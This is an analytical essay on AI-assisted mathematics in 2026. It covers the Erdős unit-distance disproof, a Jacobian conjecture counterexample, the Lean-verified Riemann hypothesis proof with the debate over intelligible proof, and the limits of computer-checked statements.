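| Erdős's grid | Gaussian integers | More and more | n^(1 + C/log log n) |
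| Natural generalization | One other system | More and more | Same growth as Erdős's grid |
| The model's proof | A sequence of rising degree | A fixed set | n^(1 + δ) |

Jacob Tsimerman, another contributor, had briefly looked for a counterexample using a family of number systems whose degree stayed bounded. He also thought of letting the degree rise, but he considered this "a very scary dynamic" that often fails, and there were many ways to set up the details.

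Alon and colleagues identify the rising degree as a new ingredient, but most of the other parts have precedents. Number theorists had already built the sequences of number systems and used them to construct codes and sphere packings. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument for a different purpose. A Lean version of the proof in *Beyond the Library* (2026) gives an idea of how much rests on earlier work. It runs to 14,831 lines and assumes only two earlier results, both used to show that the sequence of number systems exists.

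The model did not simply copy a finished argument. It used a laborious argument to control how a limited number of primes split, although a published method would have supplied as many primes as it needed. Alon and colleagues call this part of the proof "unnecessarily subtle". A system assembling an argument from parts could easily have missed this shortcut.

Experts describe the originality of the result differently. Arul Shankar, a number theorist, thinks it shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. These views are compatible if the new idea was to combine existing ideas. Within weeks, Bloom, Sawin and two others used related techniques to disprove the real-number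 version of another Erdős conjecture, on sums and products.

Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if someone had brought together the experts who wrote the companion paper to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent on the model's solution. But she adds that nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group. Her estimate also assumes that the group would have been told to look for a counterexample rather than a proof, and choosing between the two was a large part of the difficulty.

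Gowers proposes measuring such difficulty by how much help an expert would need to reconstruct the proof. If the hints take k bits to write down and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + t, because without the hints the expert could try all 2ᵏ possibilities. For the unit-distance problem, he suggests three hints: look for a counterexample, generalize the standard construction, and try number systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. The third hint came from Sawin, who thought an expert would probably still have substantial work to do after that.

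It seems to Gowers that the hints needed for the unit-distance proof are fairly short in total, even allowing for how surprising the first one was. He guesses that a proof like Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of Erdős's distinct-distances problem would need many more. On this view, the unit-distance proof is good evidence that intuition guided the search, but the guidance did not have to be exceptional, because a system with wide knowledge and enough time could try many short sequences of hints.

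### The model's working

OpenAI tested the model on a collection of Erdős problems, so people chose this problem. OpenAI's announcement does not give the size of the collection. According to Alon and colleagues, the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the exposition. Two mathematicians at OpenAI, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, asked outside experts to check the mathematics.

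Shankar read the model's working and found that, within its "one shot", it tried "a vast array of ideas" and dropped most of them quickly. Most of its effort went into looking for a counterexample. One passage discusses representing extremal arrangements with algebraic numbers of enormous degree, then suggests that this might be "a source of possible counterexamples" and not just an annoyance. Once the model reached the crucial idea, in a paragraph that begins "Suppose optimistically that", Shankar says it worked toward the proof quite methodically.

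The model dropped many approaches and kept pursuing a good one before it had a proof, which looks like the "nose" for progress that Gowers found lacking when he discussed open problems with ChatGPT. Shankar attributes its success to some mixture of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a tendency to attempt constructions. A single success cannot show how much each contributed. A model that always tried to build counterexamples would seem to have good intuition when a conjecture was false. Researchers would also need to see how the same model divides its effort on conjectures that turn out to be true, where always looking for counterexamples would waste time.

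The model's written working is better evidence of its computation than an explanation given afterwards, because each later token depended on the text already written. But the working is not a full record. The study of Claude's addition showed that a network can describe a different method from the one it used, and Gowers raises the possibility that a good deal of thinking goes on behind each written step. OpenAI published only an abridged version of the working, so outside readers cannot use it to count the false starts.

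### Answers already in the literature

Before May 2026, announcements that models had solved Erdős problems had a poor record. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. According to My AI News, the model had instead found solutions that were already in the literature.

Two months later Kevin Barreto and Liam Price made a similar mistake. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Barreto posted a proof of problem 333 early on Christmas morning, believing it was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved autonomously before any human. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper.

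"Open" on Bloom's website means only that nobody has told him of a solution, and many of the problems are obscure. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had used a model to work systematically through 700 problems marked as open. The team solved four this way and found forgotten solutions to nine others.

Barreto asked other users to search the literature more carefully, and by January 4 he and Price had a solution to problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier proof. An earlier solution to a famous problem is also less likely to be overlooked. Noga Alon believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry has thought about unit distances, so a published counterexample would hardly have gone unnoticed. In the companion paper, experts also traced the model's ideas back through the literature. Such checks make it very unlikely that the model found a finished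 solution in the literature, but they cannot rule out that it found a method there.

Barreto and Price's success also depended on how they phrased their requests. GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they falsely presented the problem as easier. Price then gave each solution to a fresh session of the chatbot to check, and repeated this until he had something that looked workable. He says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the results, so he relies on others. Most of the mathematical guidance came from the model, while Barreto and Price kept prompting it and selected from its output.

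### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map in three dimensions takes a point (x, y, z) to another point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. Its Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map is locally invertible, so distinct points that are close together go to different places. Over the complex numbers, a determinant that is never zero must be constant, because it is a polynomial. The Jacobian conjecture, which goes back to a question Ott-Heinrich Keller asked in 1939, states that any such map has an inverse that is also a polynomial map.

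On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, posted a counterexample that he had found using the model Claude Fable 5. It sends (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked it in the proof assistant Isabelle (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

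It is not clear from the formula where it came from. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, says that one can check the answer but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story" (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*).

Terence Tao supplied much of that story two days after the announcement in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), which builds the map out of multiplication. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) is the product of a linear and a quadratic polynomial in three ways, depending on which root the linear factor takes. Multiplication therefore sends three different pairs to the same cubic. But if the two polynomials in a pair have no root in common, a small change keeps their roots apart, and one can still tell from the product which root belongs to which polynomial.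 The map is therefore one-to-one near each such pair but not overall, as a counterexample must be.

A linear and a quadratic polynomial together have five coefficients, so Tao imposes two conditions to reduce the dimension to three. The first fixes the value of the resultant, a number that is zero exactly when the polynomials share a root. The second sets a suitable coefficient of the cubic to 1. The pairs that satisfy both conditions form a curved set, but three free coordinates describe it completely, so it is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao verifies this equivalence by calculation and calls it a miracle for which he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

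AI also contributed to the explanations. According to *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026), Andy Jiang also used AI to find a geometric account, which he posted a day after the announcement. Explaining why a result holds is part of understanding it, so this is some evidence that models can do more than produce the formula. It is weaker evidence about whether Fable understood the map when it first found it. Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, dismisses Tao's account as a report of AI-generated thoughts. Tao himself disclosed a more limited use of AI, saying that he used a chatbot to discuss aspects of the problem and confirm several of the calculations.

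Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, could tell that Alpöge had used AI but not how the model had found the map, so he looked for a way a person could have found it. Van den Essen (2026) explains in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that no coordinate of an invertible polynomial map can be a product of simpler polynomials. The third coordinate of Alpöge's map is such a product, x(2 − 3xy − x²z). Van den Essen started with the simplest similar polynomial he could think of, x + x²y + x³z, and looked for two other coordinates to go with it.

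He made the simplest choice at each step, such as having the other two coordinates involve z only to the first power and giving the remaining polynomials low degree. This eventually left only three unknown numbers, and requiring the determinant to be constant fixed all three. The result was Alpöge's map with the variables rescaled.

The determinant of a general map of this degree has about 1,300 coefficients that would need to vanish, and Tao thinks a brute-force search is highly unlikely to have succeeded. Van den Essen's choices reduce the problem to a few pages of algebra, which changes how impressive the discovery looks. If the model made similar choices, it needed good guidance to pick a promising form, but it may also have tried many simple forms and checked each one by computer. Van den Essen had the advantage of taking his starting polynomial from the finished counterexample. He admits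 that he at first thought extending x + x²y to three dimensions was too much to hope for.

Asking the model afterwards does not settle the matter. In an online discussion, j2kun quoted a later conversation in which Claude said that the seed was "almost certainly" an older map by the Russian mathematician Vitushkin, but also that it could not remember finding the counterexample. Its answer was therefore a guess based on the finished formula, much like an outside mathematician's. The guess may be right, but another participant thought there was still a gap between Vitushkin's map and a real counterexample.

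A related result has a clearer record. The Gaussian moments conjecture implies the Jacobian conjecture, so when the latter proved false, the former had to be false too. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) discloses that its author told ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro about the Jacobian result and asked whether the Gaussian conjecture might also fail in some small case. With no further help, the model produced a counterexample in four variables. Claude Fable 5, given this example, found one in three variables. In Gowers's terms, the author supplied the first hint, to look for a counterexample, and ChatGPT supplied the rest.

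### Ten results and an unknown number of failures

Counterexamples disproved both conjectures. In an August 2026 comment quoted in *OpenAI Model’s Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem* (2026), Gowers noted that this was typical of the most notable results by language models. In May, he had been relieved to learn that OpenAI's model had disproved the unit-distance conjecture instead of proving it. He thought a proof would probably have required a major new idea, whereas a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

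The ten results that OpenAI released on August 1 do not all fit this pattern. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an internal version of its model Astra found them. Some are constructions or disproofs, such as the first example of a non-sofic group, whose existence had been a central open question. Others are general theorems, including a solution of Ehrhart's volume conjecture.

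Ehrhart's conjecture concerns how large a convex shape, one without dents or holes, can be if its center of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates. In the plane, the largest possible area is 4.5, and the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2) has this area. The model determined the largest possible volume in every dimension. Because the proof has to cover every convex shape that meets the condition, the result is harder to attribute to a lucky search for a single example, though a proof can also combine known techniques. OpenAI's announcement does not quote outside experts on which ideas in the proof were new.

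The model produced the mathematical arguments and then formalized each one in Lean. People at OpenAI selected the ten results and used the same model to prepare the manuscripts. OpenAI also published a model's narration of the thinking behind each result. Such a narration can help a reader follow the proof and suggest where an idea came from, but it is weaker evidence of this than the original working because it can leave out dead ends or make a lucky choice look reasoned.

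OpenAI says finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000 in tokens, or about $200 each. This low cost is further evidence of guidance, but it covers only the tokens needed for the solutions. OpenAI also calls the ten a selection, and its announcement does not say how many problems the model failed to solve.

Wood similarly points out that the unit-distance proof does not show how often models have claimed a proof and been wrong. Unreported failures do not cancel a success, because blind search would not find a long proof even in thousands of attempts. But the failures do matter for judging how well a model guides its search, since a mathematician whose hunches work half the time can publish the same theorem as one whose hunches work once in a hundred tries.

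One project did report its failures. In May 2026 another DeepMind team announced that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If each attempt cost $300, the total was about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution, compared with $300 per solution if only the nine successful attempts are counted.

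## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the dispute over proofs nobody yet understands

Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Several independent programs have checked every step and found no errors, but mathematicians do not yet fully understand why the proof works, and some doubt that it should count as a proof. It is harder to judge than the unit-distance proof, which mathematicians could read and simplify, or the Jacobian counterexample, which anyone can check by hand.

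### What the hypothesis states

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and extends to every complex number s except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis states that every other zero has real part 1/2. The zeros matter because they control how far the primes stray from their expected number. There are 455,052,511 primes up to 10 billion, and the standard estimate is too high by only about 3,100. A zero with real part 0.9 would eventually cause errors of roughly x^0.9 in the estimate for primes up to x. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than √x, which is 100,000 when x is 10 billion.

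The Clay Mathematics Institute made the hypothesis one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Much of number theory already depended on it, and mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true" (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). Alpöge's proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about relatives of the zeta function called Dirichlet L-functions. These functions give similar control over primes in regular sequences, such as the numbers that end in 7.

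### Seventeen million lines and no paper

In August 2026, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Claude had made significant progress on a related problem but had not proved the Riemann hypothesis. By October, OpenAI had a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that all the zeros lie at least a fixed distance from the line with real part 1, but not necessarily on the line with real part 1/2. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts had worked through that proof by mid-October.

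On November 20 Alpöge posted a note that began by saying he believed he had, "working with Claude, discovered a proof". The note was four pages long and there was no paper, as Maier (2026) observed in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof was a Lean library of 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Alpöge tried to write a prose version, but it ran past 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the formal statement and the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

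### Who did what

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of Alpöge's note. Alpöge writes that he set out to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a toy setting, a simpler problem where a version of the hypothesis was already known. He says he then guided the work to the right analogue of that setting, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16, when the generalized hypothesis was complete.

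By this account, Alpöge provided much of the early guidance by choosing the problem, the ideas to combine and the setting in which to combine them. Gowers calls these choices hints, without which a system might have had to try a great many alternatives. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, likewise reports that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model. By contrast, an earlier paper on the zeta function, which lists Claude as its author, credits Claude with both the argument and its verification. According to that paper, one person posed the problem and guided the investigation, and Alpöge and a colleague studied the result afterwards.

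Alpöge's note is a weak basis for dividing the credit precisely. In it he expresses his amazement at Claude more than he documents the work, and at four pages it is too short to include Claude's working or failed attempts. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) could not tell how much of Alpöge's success came from skill in using AI and how much from access to better models and more computing power, but guessed that both contributed.

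### How the argument works

The proof builds on one that Sergei Stepanov found in 1969 for an easier version of the hypothesis, which concerns curves over finite number systems. That version involves counting the solutions of an equation. Stepanov built a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution, as (t − 2)³ does at t = 2. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. If each of the N solutions is a zero repeated m times, then mN ≤ D, so N is at most D/m. For example, if the degree is 1,000 and each zero repeats 10 times, there can be at most 100 solutions.

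A zero of a polynomial is repeated if the derivative is also zero there. The original hypothesis is about whole numbers, which have no derivatives, so Stepanov's method does not carry over directly. The new proof replaces repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one automorphic form (a function with many symmetries) into another, and each lift in the chain takes the place of one repetition.

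The proof brings in primes through number systems like the Gaussian integers, in which 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i) but 7 does not factor. Number theorists call primes like 7 inert. The core of the proof shows that inert primes cannot be much more common than expected. Suppose a suitably weighted count of them exceeds the expected value by R. The construction makes the lifted forms divisible by high powers of inert primes, and a larger R means more can be divided out. The gain over m lifts is mR. This leaves a family of very small forms that are still close to having whole-number coefficients.

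Forms like these cannot be arbitrarily small. In the plane, two arrows with whole-number coordinates (a, b) and (c, d) span a parallelogram of area |ad − bc|. This is a whole number, so unless the arrows lie along the same line, the area is at least 1. The proof uses a version of this fact in a space of very many dimensions. A separate theorem shows that the small forms, suitably shifted, fill almost the whole space. The proof then estimates the logarithm V of the volume they span, on a suitable scale, from above and from below:

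- V ≤ H − mR + E₁
- V ≥ H − E₂

H is an enormous main term, and E₁ and E₂ are errors. Combining the two lines cancels H and gives mR ≤ E₁ + E₂, so nobody has to calculate H.

A longer chain increases the gain, but it also increases the errors, which grow roughly as m² for a chain of m lifts. In a simplified model, the proof counts primes up to x and the errors add up to x + m², so R is at most x/m + m. For x = 1 million, a chain of 100 lifts gives a bound of 10,100, a chain of 1,000 gives 2,000, and a chain of 10,000 gives 10,100 again. The best length is √x, which gives a bound of about 2√x, the size of error that the hypothesis allows. A classical theorem of Edmund Landau completes the argument, because any zero off the line with real part 1/2 would make the count of primes overshoot by more than that.

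Alpöge writes that this chain length, which he says Claude suggested, should make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and he also asks what else it could have been. The model above supports both points. Once the errors have this form, simple algebra gives √x. The harder judgment was that chains of theta lifts could imitate repeated zeros at all. Alpöge writes that the ideas from the toy setting "led us" to examine these chains, but he does not say which of the two made that judgment.

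### How much people understand so far

This outline leaves out nearly all the work. For the lower bound alone, the proof has to control the denominators of certain numbers. It does this with Galois representations, Selmer groups and Euler systems, tools that also featured in Andrew Wiles's work on Fermat's Last Theorem. In Terence Tao's preliminary reading, the proof seems to draw on the full power of modern arithmetic geometry and of the Langlands program, a set of theorems and conjectures that links number theory to automorphic forms. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, reacting to an AI-generated breakdown of the code, wrote that "it basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years". Thomas Bloom thought the proof was more algebraic than OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

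These are impressions, formed within days, of which tools appear in the proof. They do not explain why the tools succeed together. Alpöge's own sketch did not help much. One expert told Quanta Magazine that it "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has gone furthest toward a readable account. His guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), written with Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, was 164 pages long when he posted it the day after the release and 265 pages long a day later. It covers only the original hypothesis and uses the language of classical number theory. He derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, together with two estimates that he proves from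 published theorems.

He reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which the guide proves outright, and indicates what the guide takes from the Lean code. Anyone who accepts the code has no reason to doubt the hypotheses, but a reader of the guide still cannot see why they hold. The second version works through the simplest case in full. It also lists the published results that the Lean proof uses, which should help specialists find the parts closest to their own work.

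Alpöge had predicted that the argument would become much simpler, "likely immediately". On November 25 Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. They also posted a version of about 300,000 lines meant to be easier to read, and Rubinstein has written an outline of the shortened proof. The table gives the time a person would need to read each version at ten seconds a line, for eight hours a day and 250 days a year.

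| Version | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Original, November 20 | 17 million | About 24 years |
| Readable edition, November 25 | 300,000 | About 5 months |
| Compact edition, November 25 | 76,000 | About 5 weeks |

A person can read a line of Lean in ten seconds, but understanding it often takes longer, and a shorter proof can be harder to follow, as with the one-line proof about even numbers. Still, length is no longer the main obstacle. Nobody could have read the original in a reasonable time, whereas a small team of specialists could read either of the new editions. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reported that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof.

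### Is it a triumph or an empty one?

Part of the reaction on the day of the release concerned a rival attempt. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced that Alessandro Masullo, working without AI, had a manuscript of more than 900 pages on the same problem. According to Mowshowitz, Masullo described it as far from ready. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician posting on Mastodon, would still rather read Masullo's attempt than "something inscrutable" from a company. Brian Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, told the *New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand.

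The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) had already made a principled version of this complaint in September 2026, after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Millennium problems. *After Math* distinguishes a logical proof, which is a valid deduction that a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which gives people ideas that they can grasp, share with other experts and use elsewhere. The two used to come together because people needed ideas to find a long proof, but AI can now produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible. On their view, an argument must be both to solve a problem, so OpenAI had supplied an answer but not yet a solution.

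They call the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes result an important contribution because it makes the result certain, and they think insight without a complete proof is at least as serious a problem as proof without understanding. Their example is Thurston's geometrization theorem for one class of three-dimensional spaces. It was a major insight, but critics argued that its incomplete proofs could block progress in the subject.

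After the Riemann proof, De Toffoli and Duede also argued, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, that people must be able to understand and share a proof for it to give them a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. Mathematicians value proofs partly for this reason, since a reader can in principle check a proof alone.

Persiflage takes the opposite side on what Alpöge should have done. If he did not understand everything in the proof, the post asks, should he have thrown it away? Conrad's objection belongs to a time when a proof could not exist unless its author understood it, and the two have now separated. The post borrows an image from the mathematician Daniel Litt, in which Alpöge found a book in a vast library and took it off the shelf, so that everyone can now try to read it. "Now the work on RH can begin," it concludes. (Persiflage later agreed with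 a reader that the image wrongly suggests a lack of agency.)

Both sides agree that people do not yet understand the proof and should try to. Part of the dispute is about the word "proof", and mathematicians could settle that part by saying "formal proof" when they mean one. The rest is about what mathematics has gained so far. "Empty" is too strong, because the hundreds of results that assumed the hypothesis no longer need the assumption, and that would be true even if nobody ever read the code. The argument about trust is also weaker than it seems, because dozens of people have compiled the code themselves and do not have to take the word of Alpöge or Claude. They do have to trust a checking program and a computer, and they still do not know why the theorem is true.

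De Toffoli and Duede make a stronger case about why the problem mattered. Number theorists were already confident that the hypothesis was true, so certainty was never the main thing they lacked. Williams quotes Tao saying in March that mathematicians prize such problems because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Williams thinks it is too early to tell whether Alpöge's proof contains either, because the proof is long, broad and rough. The chains of theta lifts are a promising candidate for a new connection. If they turn out to be useful on other problems, the triumph will not have been empty, although mathematicians will have had to work to extract its value.

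That work currently earns less recognition than finding a proof. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes that universities give new and compelling "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that has traditionally gone to proofs of open problems.

### The four-color theorem and Tymoczko's argument

Mathematicians have argued before about a proof that nobody could read in full. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring countries differ. They supposed that some maps need five colors and considered the smallest such map. It cannot contain a country with only three neighbors. If it did, four colors would be enough for the smaller map left by removing that country, and the country could then be put back in a color its neighbors did not use. Appel and Haken listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries,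 at least one of which the smallest map would have to contain, and used a computer to show that it could contain none of them.

Three years later the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this result changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning a person can take it in and check it from beginning to end. No person could survey the computer's part of Appel and Haken's proof, so belief in the theorem rested partly on something like an experiment. Tymoczko imagined a community on Mars with a mathematical genius called Simon, who at first gives ordinary proofs but later justifies some results only by saying he has verified them. The other Martians learn to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, though people have better grounds for trusting computers than the Martians have for trusting Simon.

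Claude resembles Simon, but mathematicians have not taken its word for the Riemann hypothesis. They have all the steps, and people who had no part in finding the proof built the programs that check them. The new proof is therefore better verified than Appel and Haken's was in 1976, when no proof assistant had checked their argument, but it depends on computers far more. Appel and Haken knew why their strategy worked and understood the test that the computer applied in each case. They needed the computer only because there were too many cases to check by hand. People are still trying to follow the strategy of the Riemann proof.

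A closer precedent may be the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. A commenter on the Persiflage post pointed out that mathematicians accept it although nobody understands the whole proof. The original proof fills well over 10,000 journal pages by many authors. But each part had an author who understood it, so the understanding is spread across a community.

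| | Four-color theorem, 1976 | Finite simple groups | Riemann hypothesis, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people understand the strategy? | Yes | Yes | In outline |
| Has a person understood each part? | Yes, apart from the individual cases | Yes, a different person for each part | Not yet |
| What makes it hard to survey? | Nearly 2,000 cases | More than 10,000 pages | 76,000 to 17 million lines of code |

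The obstacle may also be less permanent. A proof of the four-color theorem from the 1990s still needed a computer to check 633 arrangements, and a reader would learn little more by going through them. A long proof made of ideas is worth reading at any length, and it can shrink when somebody sees that two of the ideas are the same or that a detour is unnecessary.

The philosopher Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko in 1980 that people want proofs to be surveyable so that they can check them, but that surveyability is not part of what makes something a proof. Good proof checkers make Teller's reply more persuasive, since they provide assurance without requiring anyone to survey the proof. But the reply does not address the demand for understanding. De Toffoli and Duede could accept that Lean gives all the certainty anyone needs and still say that a reader wants to know what makes the theorem true.

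### Did Claude understand its own proof?

Claude may have understood the proof even if people do not. The proof uses methods from across modern number theory, and few people know all of them. A specialist in one could fail to follow the argument simply because it draws on the others. People's difficulty therefore comes mostly from the size of the proof and their own training.

Evidence about the model has to come from what it did. The system found a valid argument of this size within six weeks, which is overwhelming evidence of guidance, since an unguided search could not have done it. Some of that guidance came from Alpöge. If his account is right, Claude's proposal about the length of the chain was a judgment that a route was promising, made before there was a proof. Intuition as guidance requires such a judgment, and the formal proof alone would not show that Claude had made one.

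Understanding a proof also involves explaining it, adapting it and knowing where it would fail. The first evidence on explanation was a 250,000-page account that its own discoverer found unreadable. This suggests that the system could not separate the main ideas from routine detail, or at least did not do so when asked. Rubinstein's guide suggests that models can explain the proof better when an expert directs them, though the guide leaves the hardest parts unproved. Proving the generalized hypothesis is not separate evidence of adaptation, because the proof establishes it directly and obtains the original as a special case. Alpöge expects the method to reach the extended Riemann hypothesis, a further generalization. If Claude proved that without help, it would be better evidence, particularly if the argument needed substantial changes.

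The rapid shortening could be a sign of understanding, depending on how it happened. A program can delete unused lemmas, merge duplicates and replace long calculations with a single tactic without understanding the argument. Since many parts of a large Lean project may prove nearly the same fact, this tidying could explain much of the reduction. Finding a more direct proof, or one general lemma that covers dozens of special cases, requires knowing what the argument depends on. Comparing the two versions could show how much of the shortening came from each kind of change. Sernau and his colleagues also worked on the rewrite, so even a more direct proof would be evidence about the people and the model together.

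The proof's original length is weaker evidence of a lack of understanding than it seems. A mathematician who wrote more than 200 times as much as necessary would seem confused, because writing each extra page takes time and effort, but a system whose proof only has to pass Lean's checks has little reason to be brief.

Claude's own testimony would not settle much. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* gives Claude's account of the research behind an earlier result, written from the logs of its own runs. That makes it more trustworthy than a recollection, but Claude rewrote it for readability, and nobody had independently verified the mathematical working it describes. Models also seem to be poor judges of what they can do. Mowshowitz reports that when Claude was asked for the chance that an effort of this kind would succeed within 40 days, it answered 0.05% and called anything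 above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

An oral examination would be more informative than testimony. The examiner could weaken one hypothesis of a central lemma and ask Claude, without access to Lean, where the existing proof fails and how it might be repaired. The examiner could then use Lean to confirm where the proof fails, and a specialist could judge any repair Claude proposed.

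## What a computer-checked proof guarantees and how the check can fail

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof within a day, before anyone understood it. Eight days before the proof came out, Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, had explained what such a certificate depends on. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, he poses four questions about any theorem that comes with Lean code:

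1. Does the formal statement say what the prose statement says?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it rely on an error in Lean?

People who write their own Lean code usually know the answers. When AI writes the code, perhaps nobody has read it, so somebody has to run the tests.

### Does the formal statement say what the prose says?

Lean cannot tell whether the statement it checks is the one the author intended, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* points out. Buzzard's example is a definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Slightly rearranged, it reads:

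```lean
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

In words, for all natural numbers n, a, b and c, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. Lean compiles this definition without an error. But Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the statement is false when a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, because 0 + 0 = 0. A correct version must also require a, b and c to be positive.

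This mistake is fairly harmless, because a false statement has no valid proof and anyone who tried to prove it would get stuck. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. Suppose someone repaired the definition by adding a > 0, b > 0 and c > 0, but mistyped the last condition as c < 0. No natural number is below 0, so no numbers meet the conditions and the statement has no counterexamples. Lean would accept a very short proof of it. The name `FermatsLastTheorem` would not prevent this, because Lean does not check that names match what they stand for.

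A Lean expert would spot either mistake quickly, since the statement is one line long and uses only concepts from Mathlib. Other statements need concepts that Mathlib lacks. According to Buzzard, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. If a definition in that code is wrong, the statement is about something other than the Hodge conjecture.

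The company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups has the same difficulty. The theorem sorts all these groups into several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from the AI-generated library Tau Ceti. About 5,600 of them contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means, including those of the sporadic groups. At ten seconds a line, a person could read these in about two working days, but Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

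He thinks the proof by Axiom's system is the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the code defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and therefore unprovable. This reasoning doesn't cover mistakes that make the list too long. If a faulty definition let in a whole class of groups instead of one, the theorem would be weaker than the real one and perhaps much easier to prove, so someone still has to read the definitions to rule that out.

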